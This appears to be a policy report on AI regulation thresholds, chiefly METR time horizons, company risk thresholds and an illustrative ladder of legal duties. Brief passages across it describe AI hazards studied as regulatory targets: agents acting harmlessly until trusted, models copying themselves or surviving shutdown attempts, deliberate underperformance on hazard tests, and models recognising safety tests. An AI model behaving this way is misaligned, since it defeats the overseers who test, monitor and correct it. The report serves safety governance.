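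How late these thresholds come is partly a matter of interpretation. Anterola and colleagues show that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can imply the same amount of extra progress. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled pace for a year, which adds 12 months of progress to the usual 12. OpenAI's is a fivefold pace for three months, which adds four months of progress in each month, or 12 in total. But OpenAI's requires a much more capable AI, because the same gain has to come in a quarter of the time. A company whose pace doubled and stayed there would never cross OpenAI's threshold.

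### Proposals based on autonomy or task length

The forum post proposes the most direct use of a time horizon, which is to stop when METR's 50% horizon passes two months. Two months is a guess at how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept. Two work months are about 334 hours, or 3.6 doublings above METR's November figure, so at the current pace models would reach the limit around December 2027. The post calls the two-month limit somewhat arbitrary and possibly too permissive, and puts more weight on having a commitment that outsiders can check. That priority is reasonable, but METR can't yet check whether a model has passed this limit, because it has no suite of two-month tasks.

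Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes regulating how long an agent may act alone, rather than the length of the tasks it can do. He mainly objects to existing rules' reliance on training compute, because much of an agent's planning ability comes from computation while it runs. Regulators would also find this computation hard to measure, because agents can work in parallel, reuse earlier results or train themselves on what they have worked out.

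Actions are easier to observe, so Osogami proposes a limit on the number an agent takes before a person must step in. Regulators would raise the limit to T actions once there is good evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk. Developers would submit a list of the actions the agent can take, the proposed limit with an explanation of how they count actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The agent would count its own actions and stop at the limit. Developers who broke the rules would face penalties.

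Osogami's limit is close to a time-horizon band, but it counts actions instead of hours of human work. Actions don't convert to hours at a fixed rate, because one action might run a single command or start a program that works for hours. Osogami lets developers define actions differently for each type of agent and count only those with real effects outside the agent. That flexibility makes the rule workable, but a developer could also use it to stretch the limit by packing more into each action.

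Gathering enough evidence is a bigger problem. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one sequence in a million ends in disaster, a developer would need about three million sequences without a disaster. That figure holds only if the agent behaves the same way throughout, and Osogami warns that an agent might act harmlessly until people trust it. A limit on sequence length also does little to prevent short attacks on many targets. Osogami extends the idea to groups of agents by counting their joint actions, but has no solution for agents that happen to work towards the same result without communicating.

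According to Osogami, Cohen and colleagues propose that nobody should develop dangerously capable "long-term planning agents", which plan over long periods far better than people do. Time horizons are supposed to measure this ability, but the only specific test they suggest for which agents to forbid is the amount of computing power used in training.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds for automated research. They came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. A company crosses the first when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then it should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computers.

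The first threshold amounts to a researcher uplift of about two if a company's research output is proportional to its staff. Taking away AI that makes everyone twice as fast would then halve output, as would laying off half the staff. The threshold is lower if a company can lose half its staff without losing half its output. Estimates of the uplift at Anthropic range from just under 3 to about 12, so Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold. It is less clear whether the company has the matching safeguards, because METR found flaws in its monitors.

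The second threshold is much higher. AI agents would have to be able to improve enough within about a year that they could cause tens of millions of deaths or disrupt key government institutions, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. They would also have to do it with "little compute", which Clymer and colleagues define generously as less than 100 times what a leading developer uses for training. By then, developers should promptly tell their governments about new catastrophic risks and have security that can stop both well-resourced attackers and the AI itself from taking the software.

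Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". One of their indicators is whether agents can complete tasks that take researchers weeks, along with how much code agents write and what staff think of the agents' help. They also estimate that most of the safety practices need more than two years of preparation. At the current pace, horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years, so a company that began preparing at a one-hour horizon might be ready when horizons reach 100 hours.

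### A common minimum across companies

Anterola and colleagues try to turn the companies' different thresholds into minimums that outsiders can check. For AI research, their minimum is progress at five times the trend for at least three months, because this is compatible with all three companies' wording. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They also considered METR's time horizon but set it aside because, by May 2026, too few of its tasks were still too hard for the best models.

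The calculation divides the gain in a company's index score by the time between two of its models, then divides that rate by the company's earlier rate. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161. That is 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times Anthropic's earlier rate of 16.4 points a year. The result is more than double the earlier rate but only about half the proposed minimum.

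For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases it. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher for downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards. If releasing the weights doubled the factor, a model that would add $800 million of harm a year through public access would instead add $1.6 billion, even though its time horizon would be the same.

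However, nobody could check such a figure against actual losses. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so an extra $1 billion would be too small to detect. They therefore have to model the harm from test results, chiefly AISI's 32-step simulated attack, and they describe many of their inputs as illustrative.

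They couldn't set any minimum for biological weapons. No single available test covers the whole process, still distinguishes between the best AI models and is widely accepted, and there are almost no past attacks to calibrate a risk model with. They say a future minimum should measure how much an AI model helps with the hardest practical stages, since good answers to written questions may not change a project's chance of success.

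### Inputs, abilities and outcomes

The table lists the triggers roughly in the order they are reached. Dates based on task length use METR's figures at a 50% success rate.

| Trigger | Kind | When it fires |
|---|---|---|
| EU's 10²⁵ operations | Input | By 2024 |
| Anthropic's former checkpoint, 2 to 8 hours | Ability | During 2025 |
| Microsoft's "multiple days", read as 16 hours | Ability | Late August 2026 |
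| OpenAI's Critical level for cyber | Ability | September 2026 |
| Anthropic's doubling of progress | Outcome | Plausibly by July to October 2026 |
| Proposed halt at two work months | Ability | Around December 2027 |
| Fivefold progress for three months | Outcome | Not yet |

Inputs are the easiest triggers to audit and can give the earliest warning, because a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before it starts training. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. The forum post cites an Epoch AI estimate of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which it treats as badly uncertain. If that is how long the requirement takes to halve, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need between 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a limit fixed at 10²⁶ would miss it.

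Training compute also stays the same when users let a model work for longer, even though doing so more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's hacking horizon. Revenue is an even weaker measure of danger, since it mostly shows which companies can afford to comply. It is a poor guide to the risk from a model that a small developer releases for anyone to download.

Ability triggers are closer to the hazard, and evaluators can apply them before release. But they depend on tests that become too easy as models improve and that developers may run badly, and the same ability can cause very different amounts of harm depending on who has access. Time horizons are ability triggers that are easier to compare across companies than phrases such as "reasonably hardened targets", but less specific to any one hazard.

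Outcomes are the triggers most closely tied to harm, but they usually appear last. The progress that Anterola and colleagues measure for a new model happened before that model could help with research, so the pace may already be higher by the time it is measured. A company could also hold a model back to keep its measured pace down, so Anterola and colleagues suggest that auditors look at unreleased models. Anthropic's threshold also requires someone to decide whether AI caused the speed-up, though Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress may deserve a response whatever its cause, because it brings the other hazards closer.

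A late trigger matters more for some hazards than for others. A company can still change course after its research has doubled in pace, and regulators can learn from many small cyberattacks before a large one. Neither is possible with a biological attack or with AI copies that nobody can shut down, so a trigger that takes effect only after the outcome is close to useless for them.

Microsoft's framework combines two kinds of trigger. Microsoft tests every model that falls under the frontier AI laws, so computing power largely determines which models it tests. The test results then determine which safeguards apply. An input such as computing power is good enough for choosing which models to test, because a mistake leads to an unnecessary test. It would be a poor basis for choosing safeguards, where a mistake could hold back a harmless model or release a dangerous one.

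## Attaching duties to each band

Researchers already sort AI agents by how long their tasks would take a human. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, has five tiers, divided at a minute, an hour, a day and a week of active work, excluding waiting time. These tiers describe what agents can do. An obligation ladder would also attach legal duties to each tier, with stricter duties for models with longer time horizons.

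### An illustrative ladder

The bands and duties in this table are only an illustration. The bands use the 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks and cover every model a developer has, released or not. Each band includes the duties of the bands below it.

| Rung starts at | New duties | Main hazard | Evidence for placing the rung here |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | Registration, incident reports | Short cyberattacks on many targets | Fairly strong |
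| A workday | Direct hazard tests, stronger protection of model weights | Break-ins to whole networks, copying of models to other machines | Moderate, mostly from laboratory tests |
| A work week | Outside assessment before internal use | Automated AI research | Strong for the hazard, but it appeared at shorter horizons |
| A work month | Licence or prohibition | AI that replaces researchers or survives attempts to shut it down | Weak |

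The lowest band needs the least evidence because its duties are the least burdensome. Registration would show a regulator which models to ask about when attacks increase, as they did in autumn 2026. Incident reports would provide data on real harm, which could later show whether the higher bands are set at the right levels.

The best evidence for the workday boundary is the copying experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, but this is only one pair of models on easy targets. The duty to protect the weights may belong in the band below, because anyone who steals them can remove the model's safeguards, and because Anthropic tightened its security for a model with a horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes.

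The duties for the work-week band apply before internal use because a model can do harm before its release. The Hugging Face break-in, described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), began during OpenAI's internal testing of its models, so a check at release would have come too late.

Internal models also reach each boundary before public ones. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, calculates that Anthropic's internal models averaged about five points ahead of its public ones on the company's capability index from late February to late September 2026. If five points are worth one doubling of the horizon, as they once were on Epoch AI's index, an internal model reaches 40 hours when the public one reaches 20. At METR's pace, the best public horizon passed 20 hours around early October. By then, METR had spent nearly two months at Anthropic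 investigating an acceleration that had already happened. The 40-hour boundary is therefore too high for automated research, even if regulators measure internal models.

The evidence is weakest for the top band, which carries the heaviest duty, because nobody knows the hazard horizon for either of its hazards. The reason to act anyway is that the harm might be irreversible.

A regulator could also restrict how companies use such a model without banning it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. Horizons currently grow 5.7-fold in nine months, so a company whose newest model had a horizon of one work month would have to do its research with a model whose horizon was about 30 hours. Brinton would instead allow only publicly released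 models in research, which would let outsiders see the tools behind a company's progress.

A freeze would be stricter, because it bars companies from using models above a set level of capability for AI research. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap on the share of computing power spent on capabilities research to be about as good as a lag or a freeze, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze, because a cap slows progress immediately and the other measures have longer-term benefits.

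All these rules need enforcement inside the company. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any of them by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. Auditors would therefore have to verify how the company uses its computing power before a limit on internal use could have much effect.

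### How long a developer stays on each rung

The time a leading developer spends in a band is the number of doublings across the band multiplied by the doubling time.

| Band | Doublings | Time at 3.6 months per doubling | Time at seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour to workday | 3.0 | 11 months | 21 months |
| Workday to work week | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Work week to work month | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |

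The first figure matches what happened. The longest public time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released eleven months later, had one of about 12 hours.

Clymer and colleagues expect that protecting AI software from the most capable attackers would take "years of concerted effort", but all three bands together last less than 27 months. At the current pace, if a developer needs two years to secure its weights, it has to start when its best model has a horizon of about five minutes to finish by the workday boundary. If it started a six-month upgrade at that boundary, the horizon would reach about 25 hours by the time the upgrade was finished.

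If a band requires protection for model weights, that protection should therefore already work when a model reaches the band, and a separate duty to start building it should apply one or two bands earlier. Clymer and colleagues similarly want companies to strengthen security step by step as they automate their research.

Outside assessments fit into the bands more easily. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and METR's study of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators at OpenAI couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

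A company would still find it hard to accept an eleven-week assessment before internal use. New models can follow each other about that quickly, so the company would almost always have one waiting. Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. The assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators who already know the company's systems could start work on a model before its training ends.

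Frequent reports matter at the current pace of progress. A developer that passed an annual audit with a model at the workday boundary could have one with an 80-hour time horizon, twice the work-week boundary, before the next audit.

There may not be enough evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for METR and names two other partners, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators. But evaluators need technical expertise, and Anthropic adds that they shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. METR already warns that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure a public model's horizon some time after release or not at all.

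Tests for the next band also take time to build. If a regulator wanted 50 tasks that each take a person a work month, and had two people attempt each one, the attempts would take 16,700 hours of expert work. Fourteen experts working full time would need about seven months, which is as long as the best models will spend in the band below.

### The horizon as sole trigger or as a screen

A regulator could use the ladder in two ways. It could attach duties directly to the horizon, so that every model at 167 hours needs a licence. Or it could use the horizon only to decide which models developers must test directly for hazards, and base any further duties on the results.

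The second design uses the time horizon in the way older proposals use training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute only as an initial filter, so that most models don't need detailed tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should not determine whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. A time horizon is more directly related to the hazards than compute is, but a horizon measured on software tasks is still a poor proxy for biological risk.

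The argument for the first design is that direct judgments of danger are slow and open to dispute, as the late and uncertain warning about Anthropic's July models showed. If Anthropic's threshold had been a time horizon, the company could have forecast when its models would reach it and prepared.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues would ideally limit risk itself, for example to less than 1% existential risk per month, and have independent assessors enforce the limit. (A constant 1% a month would add up to about 11% a year.) This would reward a company for switching to less efficient but safer methods, which a capability limit would not. But risk assessment is subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could do more damage with a risk limit. They would therefore start with simpler rules and move to risk limits later.

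Horizon estimates are uncertain, though. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide that the model could belong in any of the first three bands. METR found that reasonable alternative ways of fitting the curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. A 35% reduction would move a model from 12 hours to 7.8, just below the eight-hour workday boundary. When METR introduced its enlarged task suite, it acknowledged that people had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A developer facing an expensive duty could dispute the estimated times for the other 26.

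Adding more long tasks to the test suite would make such disputes less likely. When METR enlarged its suite, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

Which design is better depends on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. In an invented example, ten models a year reach a rung and three of them are dangerous. Hazard tests wrongly clear a tenth of the dangerous models and wrongly flag a tenth of the harmless ones.

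| Design | Harmless models under the duty | Dangerous models that escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon imposes the duty | 7 | 0 |
| Test results impose the duty | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The tests spare 6.3 harmless models a year and miss 0.3 dangerous ones, so they are the better choice unless missing a dangerous model is more than 21 times as bad as burdening a harmless one. For an incident-reporting duty, which burdens developers very little, the ratio is probably far higher than 21, so the horizon alone should trigger the duty. For a prohibition, both harms could be enormous, and people who disagree about the size of the risk will disagree about the ratio.

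Most duties on the illustrative ladder only gather information, so basing them on the time horizon does little harm when it misjudges a model. The choice of trigger matters most for protecting weights and for the licence. A compromise is to presume that these two duties apply once a model reaches the relevant rung, and let the developer remove them by showing through direct tests that the model isn't dangerous. Slow or inconclusive tests would then delay the developer without leaving the public unprotected. But the developer would benefit if the model scored poorly, so someone independent would have to run the tests and look for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming.

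Any ladder also treats models at 39 and 41 hours very differently, even though METR can't tell them apart. A gradual duty would avoid this. A forum proposal from ptd (2026), *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, would have companies use a quarter of their computing power for safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the share rising after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. If five points still correspond to one doubling, 205 is about seven doublings away, or more than two years at the current pace. The duty would reach its first target long after models had passed the top rung.

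### Pilots, plutonium and pathogens

Pilot licensing already uses hours as a screen. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires at least 40 hours of flying for a private pilot's licence, 250 for a commercial one and usually 1,500 for an airline pilot's. The hours only make candidates eligible, and an examiner then tests their flying. Pilots of large aircraft also need a separate rating for each type. Similarly, a model's time horizon on software tasks doesn't prove what it can do in a laboratory.

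Hours can also be the wrong measure. After an airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, Congress passed a law that led to a general requirement of 1,500 flight hours for airline co-pilots, even though both pilots in the crash had already flown more than that.

Rules for nuclear material show how a buffer can work when the danger point is well understood. Under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the strictest category starts at two kilograms of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses eight kilograms as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb, so the strictest rules start at a quarter of the danger point. The eight-kilogram figure is based on physics, but there is no comparable way to calculate the time horizon at which an AI could survive a shutdown attempt.

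Biology laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. The level depends on how severe a disease is, how it spreads, whether a treatment exists and what the laboratory does. Diagnostic work on samples containing HIV can take place at level 2, while producing large, concentrated amounts of the virus calls for level 3. A scale that grades only the AI model leaves out how the model is used, even though the same model can be fairly safe in a chat window and dangerous with access to a company's servers.

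These grades track danger because people have seen the diseases and crashes, and know how a bomb works. They also apply to things that change slowly. A quantity of plutonium doesn't grow on its own, while the best AI time horizon grows about tenfold a year. Charnock and colleagues note that onsite inspection is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production, but inspectors in those industries don't have to assess a new and more capable system every few months. Some AI models can also apparently recognise a safety test, which a pathogen can't do.

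### Five hard cases

Both designs miss a model that gives expert biological advice but has a 20-minute horizon, because it falls below the first rung and a screen leads to tests only for the models it selects. Lowering the first rung to 20 minutes would bring in many harmless models and still miss a biology model with a 10-minute horizon. Biological risk needs a different screen, such as training compute or a short written test of laboratory troubleshooting. A written test can overstate what a novice would achieve with the model's help, but that matters less when the result only triggers a fuller evaluation.

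A model that can only do mathematics poses the opposite problem. Suppose it solves problems that take mathematicians two months but can't operate a computer. On a mathematics suite it would be past the work-month boundary and need a licence, while on METR's software tasks it might not reach an hour. Requiring the licence looks too strict, but relying on the software result could be too lenient, since a strong mathematics model might help design better training algorithms or find flaws in encryption. The screen works better here, because a regulator could count the model's longest horizon in any field, then test it for those specific uses and drop the other duties if it did badly.

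A model's own horizon can be misleading when someone can run many cheap copies of it. If someone ran 10,000 copies of a model with a two-hour horizon, it would still count as a two-hour model under METR's rule for separable work. Osogami warns that as more copies search for a solution, it becomes more likely that one will find a loophole and break an important constraint. If the chance is one in 10,000 per run, 10,000 runs have a 63% chance of at least one such failure. An evaluator who tested the model 300 times would have only a 3% chance of seeing one.

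Evaluators could measure the horizon of a whole team of agents, but customers often assemble teams that the developer never sees. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that EU oversight should shift to the orchestration layer, where agents interact with one another and with outside systems. They also propose a "traffic light" system, in which the authorisation an agent needs depends on the task's risk, and a list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. Such rules apply to how people use agents as well as to how companies train models, but they would do little about criminals, who won't ask for authorisation.

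Better tooling can move a model into a higher band after its release. The larger token budget that lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's hacking horizon would move it from the first band to the second with no new training. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar gap in the EU AI Act, which ties its strictest duties mainly to a system's intended use or a model's training compute. Those duties can therefore stay the same when someone gives an agent new powers that increase its risk.

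A regulator could require new measurements every quarter, or add a margin to the first measurement to allow for later improvement. If tooling can multiply a horizon by 3.4, as the extra tokens did for GPT-5.3 Codex, the margin would apply the workday duties to a model once it measured about 2 hours 20 minutes. Repeated measurement is more accurate, but it may be unfair to the model's developer when another company wrote the tool. If the horizon is the sole trigger, the tool's release could suddenly subject the developer to a costly duty. If the horizon is only a screen, the developer would only have to run the hazard tests again.

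Open-weight releases are the hardest case, because most of the ladder's duties assume that the developer still controls the model. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can't protect them, see most incidents or withdraw the model if a regulator revokes its licence. The developer therefore has to finish all the checks before publication and allow for later improvements. With the same factor of 3.4, an open model with a measured time horizon of 12 hours could later reach 41 hours, so it should meet the work-week duties before release.

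Taken literally, the workday rung might already forbid the best open models, because a developer can't both protect a model's weights and publish them. Those models may have horizons of roughly 9 hours. A legislature could make an exception for models that pass direct hazard tests after evaluators have trained them to stop refusing dangerous requests. That would still allow open releases that add little danger, but developers in other countries could publish models that failed the tests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect limits on American companies to also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal.
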